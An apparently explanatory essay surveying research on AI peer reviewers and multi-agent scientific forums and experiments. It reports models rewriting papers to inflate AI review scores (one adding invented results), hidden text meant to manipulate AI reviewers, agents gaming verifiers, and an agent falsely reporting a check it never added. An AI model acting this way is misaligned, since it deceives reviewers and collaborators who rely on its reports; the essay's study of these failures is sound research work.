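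The AI scores in the simulation had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. Human scores for the same papers had a correlation of only 0.14 with each other, so an AI score predicted a given human's score about as well as another human's score did.

What is unusual is how well the models agreed with each other. They might share a sense of quality that individual humans apply inconsistently, or they might share a bias. A standard correction for noisy measurements gives a rough idea of which. It divides the correlation between two kinds of reviewer by the square root of the product of the correlations within each kind:

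0.15 / √(0.49 × 0.14) = 0.57

This figure would be near 1 if models agreed with each other only about what humans also agree about, and near 0 if their agreement had nothing to do with human standards. So both explanations are probably partly right, although 60 papers are too few to put much weight on the exact value.

### Same criticisms, different scores

The correlations between AI reviewers' scores were almost identical in Agents4Science and in Baumann and colleagues' simulation, at 0.48 and 0.49, even though the first seems to show the reviewers disagreeing widely and the second seems to show them agreeing too much. The two results are compatible because a reviewer has to both find a paper's faults and decide how much they matter.

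Suppose that North submits its drug trial as a paper. Two AI reviewers both object that the trial had only 200 patients and that nobody has repeated it. One considers this a serious weakness and gives the paper 3 out of 6. The other considers it normal for a first trial and gives the paper 5. Their written reviews could be almost the same, but only the second score would get the paper past a cut-off of 4.0. If the second reviewer is more lenient on every paper, the two sets of scores will also correlate strongly.

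Something similar happened with the criticisms at Agents4Science. The three models' average scores differed widely, but their reviews of one submission all included the same criticism, that its abstract didn't match its contents.

### Judging each criticism separately

Two reviewers can make different points in similar words, so Kim, Yoon and colleagues split reviews into single criticisms for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). They collected the original human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts with access to the supplementary files and any computer code. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

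| Reviewer | Correct (%) | Correct, significant and well evidenced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 50.2 |
| Worst human | 79.1 | 36.2 |

The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often important. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant.

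I think this is the best evidence in favour of AI reviewers, but it makes them look a little better than they are. Kim and colleagues limited each model to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged almost nine and included small points that a shorter list would have left out. The AI criticisms also had a distinctive layout, so the scientists could presumably recognise them. Judging whether a criticism is significant is also partly a matter of taste. When two scientists judged the same criticisms, their kappa for significance was 0.31, about the same as for the two researchers who rated papers for the food review. All 82 papers eventually appeared in good journals, so the study can't show whether the models would have caught a paper that deserved rejection.

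Kim and colleagues confirmed that AI reviewers repeat each other. They paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21 per cent of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3 per cent of pairs from two humans.

That sevenfold gap is partly due to the number of criticisms in each review, about four in the AI reviews and nine in the human ones. Two identical lists of four criticisms contain 16 pairs, of which four match, or 25 per cent. Two identical lists of nine contain 81 pairs, of which nine match, or 11 per cent. The human figure could therefore never have been as high as the AI one. Relative to these maximums, the AI reviewers still overlapped roughly three times as much as the humans.

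An editor may find it more useful to know how much a new reviewer adds. One AI reviewer raised 27 per cent of the criticisms in a given human's review, and another human raised 26 per cent. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and the scientists judged 82 per cent of these to be correct. So replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI system would reduce the variety of criticisms only slightly, but replacing all three would reduce it more. Together, the three models commented on 83 per cent of the places in a paper that a human had criticised, but made the same criticism only 46 per cent of the time.

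The models and the human reviewers also tended to raise different problems. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that the models more often complained about missing comparisons with existing methods, while human reviewers more often mentioned how much computing a method needed. In Kim and colleagues' study, the most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that they were unfamiliar with a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that material was missing but didn't consider this a fault, because CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps it internal and doesn't expect authors to release it.

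Other disagreements had a right answer. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution in China had ignored a known bias in climate models, but the paper had corrected for it with an equation and seven lines of explanation. An editor could settle that dispute by checking the paper. Kim and colleagues attribute mistakes like this to how much the models had to read, because a model that runs out of room for text summarises what it has read and loses details.

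AI reviewers are also good at reading a lot of material. GPT-5.2 compared the formulas in a physics paper with the authors' code and found that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had run. The expert who judged this criticism was impressed, and admitted to rarely looking at code because it takes too long.

Newer models don't clearly do better. Kim and colleagues used their data to build an automatic test judged by an AI system. A model's score combines the share of its criticisms that are good with the share of the humans' good criticisms that it finds. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5, compared with 50.9 for the older Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 41.4, compared with 47.4 for the older GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.4's score rose to 58.6 when Kim and colleagues let it make up to 15 criticisms instead of five, so the test partly measures how much a model is allowed to write.

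### Rewriting a paper for its AI reader

Authors who can guess how an AI reviewer will react can tailor their papers to it. Baumann and colleagues gave each of their 60 papers to GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4, along with an AI review of it, and had the model rewrite the paper to get a higher score. No human checked the rewrites, and nobody ran new experiments. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

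GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which suggests that they may favour text from their own family of models. The rewritten papers contained more cautious words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic ones, such as "strong" and "robust". Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained an experiment with invented results and another had gained a theorem without a proof.

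It is harder to say how much of the 0.45-point gain came from such tricks, because some rewrites may have made a paper clearer, which a human reviewer might also have rewarded. To find out, Baumann and colleagues would have needed experts to score both versions without knowing which was which, and they didn't do this. GPT-5.1 raised the same objection when they had it review an early version of their manuscript. The gain is also smaller than the 1.2-point gap between the average scores given by GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An author would benefit more from being assigned the more generous reviewer than from rewriting the paper, though authors can't choose their reviewer.

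At Agents4Science, Bianchi and colleagues found two papers that used a cruder method, text meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and accepted neither. Conferences generally forbid hidden instructions, but many let authors use AI to improve their writing, so a rewrite like the ones above may not break any rule.

A high score from one AI reviewer is weak evidence that an AI-written paper is good. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a published paper, tries to improve on its method and writes up the results. The AI reviewer DeepReviewer gave the system's papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for papers from three earlier systems. Miyai and colleagues report that their own checks of the papers and the submissions to Agents4Science both exposed important limitations. One risk they list is that such systems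 could raise review scores without improving the research.

### AI reviews alongside human ones

In the largest trial of AI reviewing, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) produced AI reviews for all 22,977 submissions to its main track, which human reviewers also assessed. Survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine measures of quality, including finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. However, they thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues and to contain technical errors. Baumann and colleagues, who summarise the trial without naming the model, quote the organisers' conclusion that AI and human reviews are "complementary rather than interchangeable". Because the survey measured only people's opinions of the reviews, it doesn't show whether the AI reviews led to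 better decisions.

The first argument for AI review is that human review is unreliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers independently. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Conferences also receive more papers every year than they can find good reviewers for, and an AI reviewer has time to check the statistics and read the code. Judging by Kim and colleagues' evidence, its criticisms are at least as useful as a typical human reviewer's.

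Baumann and colleagues answer that human errors are at least varied. One reviewer's prejudice may cancel out another's, and learning to please one reviewer doesn't help an author with the next. If different models tend to make the same mistakes, adding more models won't cancel them out, and a trick that works on one may work on all. This argument seems right to me, but it is a much stronger argument against an all-AI panel than against adding one AI reviewer to a human panel.

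Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern at ICLR 2026, in 8,015 papers that each had at least one human review and at least one fully AI-generated review. If you picked one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the accepted one would have the higher average human score 82 per cent of the time. For AI scores, the figure was 71 per cent, and for all scores together it was 88 per cent. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the human and AI figures were closer, at 80 and 75 per cent. The people who made the decisions had seen these scores, so the figures show only how well the scores matched the decisions. Nobody has an independent measure of a paper's quality that could show which reviews were right.

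If I were running a conference, I would add one AI review to each paper's human reviews, keep its criticisms and discard its score. A second AI review would mostly repeat the first. Many reviewers would object even to one. In a survey that Baumann and colleagues cite, 56 per cent of the ICLR 2025 reviewers surveyed did not support official AI-generated reviews. Human reviewers who see the AI criticisms might also start to repeat them, and the panel would then lose the variety that makes it valuable.

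An experiment at NeurIPS 2026 could help measure how AI assistance affects human reviewers. It randomly assigns volunteers to review without AI, with an AI system they can use as they like, or with one that guides them through set steps. Senior reviewers then judge the reviews without knowing which group each came from.

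## What happens when research agents discuss science with one another?

On several websites, agents that different people have set up can object to each other's claims about research and reply to objections. AI reviewers at a conference, by contrast, read a paper, list its faults and stop. Some of the websites leave it to votes or discussion to decide who was right, and one runs a program that checks the answer.

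### Moltbook

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, on 28 January 2026. Agents write posts in themed communities, comment on them and vote them up or down, while humans can only read. Within three days, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) reports that security researchers at Wiz traced these agents to about 17,000 human owners. Two Moltbook agents that agree may therefore belong to the same person.

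Most owners use OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent running on a personal computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the owner installs a file of instructions, and the agent then fetches a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Much of what the agent writes is probably a response to the checklist rather than to anything its owner wanted to say.

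Wieczorek (2026), in *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, collected the site's scientific threads in late February. He searched for nine words, such as "research", "experiment" and "theory", and obtained 357 posts and 2,526 replies. He split the long texts into passages and, like Baumann and colleagues, converted the text into lists of numbers. A clustering program then grouped passages with similar numbers into 60 topics. Wieczorek labelled each topic after reading its keywords and most typical texts, then sorted the topics into ten groups.

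Only 144 passages, about 5 per cent, were about natural science or mathematics, and 106 of these concerned quantum theory and information theory. Ten were about cancer research, but the example Wieczorek prints is a request to upvote it and follow an account called CryptoBoss199. His search for "paper" also returned 24 passages about algorithmic trading, where "paper trading" means practising with pretend money.

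The largest group, with 1,208 passages, covers the identity and consciousness of AI agents. However, the clustering program could not assign 867 of these passages to any topic on its second run, and Wieczorek left them under their earlier broad heading. Without them, the group has 341 passages, and the largest group is technical discussion of how agents are built, with 692. By either count, the agents mostly used scientific vocabulary to write about themselves.

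Voting is Moltbook's only formal way to settle a contested claim, and agents hardly use it. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. More than 97 per cent of the comments had no upvotes, and the comments received only 1,084 downvotes in total. Posts received more votes, but a post's vote count barely correlated with its length or whether it included a link. Those are crude measures of quality, so votes might still have reflected quality in other ways. In Wieczorek's smaller sample, posts got more upvotes if they had more comments or dealt with philosophy, neither of which makes a claim more likely to be true.

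Arguments were also rare. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program trained on human debates to classify how comments related to the posts above them. It found no argumentative connection in 65 per cent of cases and a conflict in 0.01 per cent. The program may have missed objections that agents phrase differently from people, but the reply patterns support the same conclusion. In 86 per cent of threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and 91 per cent of authors never commented under their own post, where they could have answered an objection or conceded one.

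### Do agents on Moltbook change their minds?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents learn from votes. They took each agent's posts ten at a time and picked out the three with the highest scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and the three with the lowest. They then measured whether the agent's next ten posts had moved towards the popular ones:

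net progress = change in distance from low-scoring posts − change in distance from high-scoring posts

Distance here means difference in meaning, calculated from lists of numbers like Wieczorek's. If an agent's writing moved 0.01 further from its unpopular posts and 0.02 closer to its popular ones, its net progress would be 0.01 − (−0.02) = 0.03. The agents' actual net progress clustered around zero, and the results looked almost the same when Li and colleagues shuffled the scores at random.

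Commenting had no visible effect either. Li and colleagues compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no more similar to the one it had commented on, and random posts from the same day gave much the same result. When the researchers asked on Moltbook which agents were influential, the replies did not converge on any names, and some referred to things that didn't exist.

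These tests measure what agents write about, not what they conclude. Suppose North's assistant posted every week about its drug trial until a comment persuaded it that the drug does nothing. Its later posts would still be about the same drug and trial, so the tests might barely detect the change. The agents also had little feedback to learn from, since 54 per cent of the posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected had no upvotes.

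*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month, found that agents responded more to one another. Agents posted more after one of their posts had received many upvotes, and their writing then drifted away from the persona in their profiles. Hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies, but agents usually dropped out of a quarrel rather than escalating it. These results are compatible with the other findings, because an agent can post more often or stray from its profile without moving towards what others approved of, and can drop out of a quarrel without settling the disagreement.

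Agents responded more reliably to Moltbook's own instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the instruction files and found six changes during the 40 days. New limits on posting changed the agents' behaviour immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. So Moltbook is weak evidence that agents can't change their minds. Its agents had no shared question to answer and, for most of the period, no instruction to weigh what others wrote. The controlled experiments in the next section include both.

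### Sites built for research

On Agent4Science, AI agents share papers, write reviews and debate. People give each agent a personality and a field of expertise, and can watch the discussions. The project comes from Chenhao Tan's Chicago Human+AI Lab at the University of Chicago (it is not the Agents4Science conference). Tan's team hopes that agents will learn from each other quickly while humans direct them, according to UChicago CS, the computer science department's news site. The site's announcement doesn't include a rule for settling debates or any measured results.

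The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has published more about its own forum, which Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *AgentPanel*. Researchers post scientific questions, and 467 agents running on more than 20 language models decide whether to answer, reply to each other or award upvotes and stars. The laboratory maintains these agents, so they don't represent the researchers who ask. An AgentPanel user is more like the patient who consults several chatbots than like North or South.

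By July 2026, the agents on AgentPanel had written 26,276 answers and 166,444 comments beneath them, more than six comments per answer. Agents talking to each other therefore don't always produce flat threads like Moltbook's. AgentPanel also limits how much early answers can influence later ones by showing some agents only the question and others part or most of the discussion.

AgentPanel offers researchers a range of ideas, with votes as a rough guide, and leaves the choice to them. Cui and colleagues compared its ideas with those from a standard debate, in which a fixed group of agents answers in rounds. When both used the same model, GLM-5, AgentPanel's ideas scored higher for feasibility (6.00 out of 10 against 4.08) but lower for originality (6.40 against 6.77). These are ratings of the ideas as proposals, so they don't show whether any would work. In a trial with 20 researchers, 65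 per cent preferred AgentPanel to their usual AI tools for the breadth of ideas it offered.

ClawdLab, which Weidener and colleagues designed in response to Moltbook's failings, has a procedure for contested claims. Agents join a "lab" in one of five roles: scouts search the literature, analysts run calculations, critics look for faults, synthesizers write up the results, and a principal investigator leads. Any member can file a critique of a finished task, and the lab must resolve it before voting. Only the principal investigator can call a vote. At least half of the members, and no fewer than two, must then vote for or against, and a strict majority decides.

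Before calling the vote, the principal investigator is supposed to check the work with an outside tool, such as a program that predicts how a protein folds or one that checks a mathematical proof. Members then vote on whether the work met the lab's evidence requirements, not on whether they believe the claim. This protects the lab against an owner who registers many agents to win votes, a tactic that could work on Moltbook. It also gives one agent a lot of power, because a careless or dishonest principal investigator could accept work without checking it. Others could discover this afterwards in ClawdLab's public log.

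Nobody has shown that the procedure works. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that only their own team's agents have used ClawdLab and that they have no long-term performance data. Their worked example is a lab studying errors in protein databases, where a synthesizer joined, summarised the findings and posted its conclusions within five minutes. They describe no critique in that lab, so the example doesn't test how ClawdLab handles disagreement. ClawdLab's companion site, Beach.Science, is a looser forum where 52 agents had posted 924 hypotheses. The forum's planned system for rewarding good contributions was not yet running.

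### EinsteinArena

EinsteinArena has the clearest results of these sites and the strictest way to settle a claim. Researchers at the company Together AI and Stanford University opened it on 19 March 2026, and Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*. Anyone can enter an agent without saying who owns it. Agents can submit solutions to open mathematical problems and discuss them on a message board. Each problem has a public program, called a verifier, that scores every solution. The best solutions are also public, so any agent can download a rival's and try to improve it.

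By May 2026, agents had improved on the previous best score for 11 of the 15 problems. Most of those scores came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better solutions by repeatedly rewriting programs. Some of the gains were much larger than others:

| Problem | Better score | Previous best | EinsteinArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 604 |
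| Prime number theorem | Higher | 0.92129 | 0.99490 |
| Flat polynomials | Lower | 1.34093 | 1.28093 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9610 | 0.9626 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380876 | 0.380871 |
| 21 circles in a rectangle | Higher | 2.365832133 | 2.365832255 |

Bianchi and colleagues claim that all 11 results beat every earlier human or AI solution, but this is doubtful for the prime number theorem problem. They chose it partly because people already had much better solutions than AlphaEvolve's, yet they compare the agents' score only with AlphaEvolve's. The score is a lower bound on a ratio that mathematicians have known since 1896 to approach 1, so raising it from 0.92 to 0.99 improves a method of proof but doesn't establish a new fact about primes. Another AI system has since done slightly better than EinsteinArena's agents on the Erdős problem.

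### How a verifier ends a dispute

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions nobody knows the exact number, but an arrangement of 594 spheres proves it is at least 594.

To submit an arrangement, an agent lists the centre of each sphere. If every sphere has a radius of 1, each centre must be 2 units from the middle, and any two centres must be at least 2 units apart. The verifier adds up every shortfall:

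score = sum over all pairs of max(0, 2 − distance between the centres)

Two centres 1.9 apart add 0.1 to the score, and two centres 2.3 apart add nothing. The arrangement is valid only if the total for all 176,121 pairs is exactly zero. If one agent claims to have placed 594 spheres and another doubts it, either can run the verifier on its own computer. The doubter doesn't need to trust the other agent, follow its reasoning or know who owns it, and the number of agents on each side doesn't affect the score.

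"Exactly zero" caused trouble, however. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits and can't distinguish a tiny overlap from none, so the researchers had to rewrite the verifier to use 80 digits. An agent called KawaiiCorgi removed the remaining doubt. It reduced the error in one arrangement to about 10⁻⁵⁰ and found that the inner products of the centres were almost whole numbers. (To get an inner product, multiply two points' matching coordinates and add the results.) Since each centre is 2 units from the middle, two of them satisfy

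distance² = 4 + 4 − 2 × inner product

The distance is therefore at least 2 whenever the inner product is at most 2. KawaiiCorgi adjusted the arrangement to make the inner products exact, so the verifier could confirm it without rounding.

The larger arrangement of 604 spheres is regular enough for a person to check much of it by hand. It has 496 spheres from the earlier arrangements and 108 new ones. When the inner product of a new sphere with any other isn't a whole number, it is at most 1 + 2√2/3 (about 1.94), below the limit of 2.

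People still had to maintain the verifiers. Agents pursued high scores so aggressively that Bianchi and colleagues repeatedly had to add checks against invalid solutions and numerical errors. The researchers also decide how much better a solution must be to take first place, so that rounding differences don't change the ranking. An agent could still dispute a verifier's correctness, and the researchers would have to settle the dispute themselves.

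### How much did sharing help?

Several agents contributed to the arrangement of 594 spheres. Gradient found one with a score of 0.156, which others could improve only slightly. Woosang Lim's alpha_omega_agents then submitted a very different arrangement that scored 0.0119. Several agents refined it, and KawaiiCorgi built on this public work to reach the target score of zero.

The increase from 594 to 604 is weaker evidence of spontaneous cooperation, because Bianchi and colleagues write that they "had agents build on" the earlier result to reach 604. Agents working in the open therefore added one sphere to AlphaEvolve's 593, and the other ten came from work the researchers started. But the researchers also say that the method of rounding to exact values, which came out of the shared work, made it fairly easy to reach 600.

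In general, it is harder to tell which agent borrowed from which. Bianchi and colleagues compared 140 features of each kissing-number solution and treated an earlier solution as the source of a later one if the two were similar enough. They chose the similarity cut-off for solutions from different agents by hand. Two agents using the same method might also reach similar solutions independently.

Nobody ran the same agents without access to each other's solutions, so we don't know how much sharing helped. Extra computing also helped. On the second autocorrelation inequality, where a solution is a function made of many small steps, agents exchanged optimisation methods on the message board, and several reported better scores. The final improvement came when ClaudeExplorer, an agent run by Justin Kang, used a function with 400,000 steps, up from 100,000 in earlier solutions.

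EinsteinArena's agents did respond to one another, at least by dropping their own arrangements for better ones. That needn't involve persuasion, since a lower score is a reason to switch whether or not an agent accepts its rival's explanation, and an agent can copy a solution without reading the discussion.

### Questions that no program can check

All of EinsteinArena's problems are hard to solve but relatively easy to check. However, a verifier may settle only part of a question. It can confirm that an arrangement of 604 spheres fits, but if two agents disagreed about whether 604 is the maximum, it could help only if one of them found a larger arrangement. Some checks are also incomplete. The verifier for the prime number theorem tests a condition at ten million random points, so a solution that violates it elsewhere could pass.

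Bianchi and colleagues say they haven't established how well their design would work in other areas, such as computational biology. A leaderboard could also lead agents to pursue quick gains in the score over slower, more promising work. That risk is probably greater where the score only approximates what people care about. If Moltbook ranked medical claims by upvotes, for instance, agents could improve their ranking even if their claims were wrong.

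A program can check part of North and South's disagreement. It can add up the relapses in both trials and test whether the difference is statistically significant, but it can't determine whether the two groups of patients were similar enough to combine, or how large a reduction in relapse would justify taking the drug. The assistants could agree on those points first and then let a program calculate the answer, as long as each laboratory released the data the program needed. But if the assistants already suspect which choices would favour their own laboratories, they may argue about those points instead.

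## Do agents reach the right answer by talking a disagreement through?

Even if North's and South's assistants are only trying to produce a correct statement about the drug, whichever laboratory it favours, they could still produce a wrong one. Researchers have given groups of agents a shared question and no reason to answer it badly, and many groups did worse than a single agent with the same information.

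### Facts that only one agent knows

A hidden profile is a group task in which the facts that every member knows favour the wrong option and the facts that only one member knows favour the right one. For example, four agents have to choose between two job candidates, Ann and Beth. All four know three good things about Ann and one good thing about Beth. Each agent also knows one more good thing about Beth that no other agent knows. Each agent therefore knows three good things about Ann and two about Beth, and starts out preferring Ann, although together the four agents know five good things about Beth.

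A 2012 meta-analysis, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), found that when facts were split among the members of a human group, they talked much more about the facts they shared than about those only one member had. These groups also chose the right option less often than groups whose members all had every fact. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks that split information in this way, to test language models. Across 15 models, groups often settled on a wrong answer when they had enough information between them to find the right one, and stronger models weren't reliably better.

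Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar test on newer models. In 400 episodes per model, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which property to buy, and then voted. A majority voted for the right option about 85 per cent of the time in groups running on Claude Mythos 5, compared with 17 to 36 per cent in groups running on the other Claude models. The questions were easy, since a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

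With two options, four agents that guess will reach a correct majority less than half the time, because they can tie. If each agent tossed a coin, the right option would get at least three votes in 5 of 16 cases, or 31 per cent. The weaker groups therefore did little better than chance at best (36 per cent), and some did much worse.

Anthropic notes that members of human groups either never mention what only they know or stop pressing it once the others seem to agree. Having each agent list its facts before any agent states a preference would help with the first problem, but it wouldn't help much with the second, because the others would still have to believe a fact that only one agent can vouch for.

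### When to believe a lone source

Anthropic's other experiment tested whether agents believe too much of what they are told. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which route to take. Four scripted informants each reported on part of that world. One lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision, and nobody warned the listener. But the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy on route choices fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

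If an agent had a single setting for how readily it believes something that only one other agent reports, raising it would help in the hiring task, because the agents would believe each new fact about Beth and change their votes. But raising it would hurt in the route task, because the agent would believe the liar. Lowering the setting would protect the agent from the liar but make it ignore the facts about Beth.

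The two cases differ because other informants contradict the liar, while the facts about Beth are only unconfirmed. An agent that keeps track of who reported what can discount a source that others have contradicted and still listen to one that knows more. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that models can learn to tell these situations apart rather than just becoming more or less trusting.

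Comparing reports can expose a false claim only where the agents' information overlaps. South's assistant has never seen North's trial, so it can't catch a false relapse count this way. Anthropic points out that people have institutions for such cases, such as courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Agents usually meet without a reputation at stake or a court to appeal to.

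### Compromising with an expert

In both experiments, the agents had to work out whose information to rely on, but telling them may not be enough. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), a study from James Zou's group at Stanford University, had teams of four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. One agent on each team received the official experts' reasoning about every item. The teams held four rounds of discussion, and the researchers then measured how far each team's ranking was from the official one.

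On the yacht task, the teams' error was 56 per cent higher than their expert agent's when they weren't told who the expert was, and 59 per cent higher when they were. On the Moon task, the figures were 79 and 82 per cent. Human teams generally match their expert once they know who it is. When Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight agents, the larger teams did worse.

In the transcripts, agents treated the expert's view as one opinion among several. In one, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and their spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent then proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon task, the more often a team's non-experts proposed compromises, the further the team fell behind its expert (correlation 0.55). This doesn't prove that compromise caused the gap. The teams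 also ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small and now old models.

Compromise is sometimes the right approach. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) borrows a distinction from research on human groups. In a compensatory task, such as estimating a quantity, the group averages its members' answers, and their errors can cancel out. In a disjunctive task, the group has to pick one member's answer, and averaging a right answer with three wrong ones gives a wrong answer. Compromise also gives some protection against sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's result was barely worse. Compromise limits any one agent's influence, whether it is an expert or a saboteur.

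Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams of stronger and weaker models on 100 questions from each of five standard tests. This table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Discussion, expert named | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (professional knowledge) | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 |
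| SimpleQA (short facts) | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 |

Teams did better in these results than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports a shortfall of up to 41.1 per cent "even when told who the expert is", but that figure comes from teams that didn't know who the expert was. It also compares them with an imaginary team that gets a question right whenever any member does, including by a lucky guess. By the same calculation, teams that knew the expert fell short by 4 to 24 per cent, and they beat the best single model on four of the five tests. But no real team would get this help, because the researchers picked the expert for each question by checking which models had answered it correctly. Without it, discussion never beat the best single model, although most of the gaps are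 too small to mean much on 100 questions.

### Agreeing on a number

Sometimes agents can't agree even when any answer would do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random whole number from 0 to 50, and no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, the agents announced a number and a reason for it, then voted on whether to stop. They succeeded if they all ended up with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

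Only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded, even though none included a saboteur. Most of the others reached the 50-round limit. Groups of four succeeded in 47 per cent of runs and groups of 16 in 33 per cent. Merely warning agents that some might be malicious lowered the success rate. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 75 per cent of runs when its instructions didn't mention malicious agents and in 59 per cent when they included the warning.

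Both models were small (the other, Qwen3-8B, succeeded in just 16 per cent of runs), so current leading models may do much better. But the game doesn't require a clever model. If the agents had agreed beforehand to adopt the lowest starting number, each run would have ended after one exchange of messages. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) supports using fixed rules even when saboteurs are present. The researchers added a filter from older work on computer networks, of a kind that discards extreme values before each agent updates its own. This restored agreement in groups where every agent could message every other. North's and South's assistants should likewise use a fixed rule, not a debate, to choose between "20 per cent" and "20%".

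### Losing a right answer

Long conversations can also make things worse. In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) paired a "designer" agent, which made suggestions, with a "programmer" agent, which wrote code in C. They asked 12 pairs of open models to write a game based on the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, and let them talk for up to 10,000 rounds.

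Of the twelve pairs of agents, four had a correct program in the first round. One of these, two copies of DeepSeek-R1, kept it to the end. The other three drifted away from it after 3, 21 and 69 rounds and never got it back. The remaining eight pairs never found a correct program. Most drift began when the designer brought up a related topic. Some pairs repeated themselves for thousands of rounds, and one pair ended by saying goodbye to each other.

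The test used a single, loosely worded task, and the agents apparently never learned whether their code ran, since the researchers compiled it afterwards. A pair that could run its own program would have had a reason to keep a working version. Even so, the result suggests that saving every answer with the reasons for it would be an easy way to keep a later round from overwriting a good one. Surface signs of teamwork didn't distinguish the successful pair, since two other pairs kept to their roles and wrote code that compiled every time but never solved the task.

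### Two agents and one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of joint work. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents each add one feature to the same piece of software. They work on separate copies and can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's changes. A program then merges the two copies and tests both features. The researchers had already written a version containing all the features, so they knew the features were compatible.

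Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 that split the work of building two features succeeded in 25 per cent of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both. In a smaller experiment of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

Letting the pairs send messages didn't significantly improve their success rate. It did reduce clashing edits, because agents often told each other which lines they would change, but they didn't always discuss what the new code should do. One pair divided up the lines perfectly and still failed because the two agents had never compared the values their code would use. Similarly, two assistants could agree on who writes which paragraph of a joint statement and still count relapses differently.

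Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failures to find out why they happened. In 42 per cent, one agent clearly announced what it was doing and its partner carried on as though it hadn't. In 32 per cent, an agent broke a promise, for example by reporting that it had added a check that wasn't there. The rest were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. Pairs that began with a plan had clashing edits in 29 per cent of tasks, compared with 51 per cent for other pairs. The successful pairs also tended to make commitments specific enough to check.

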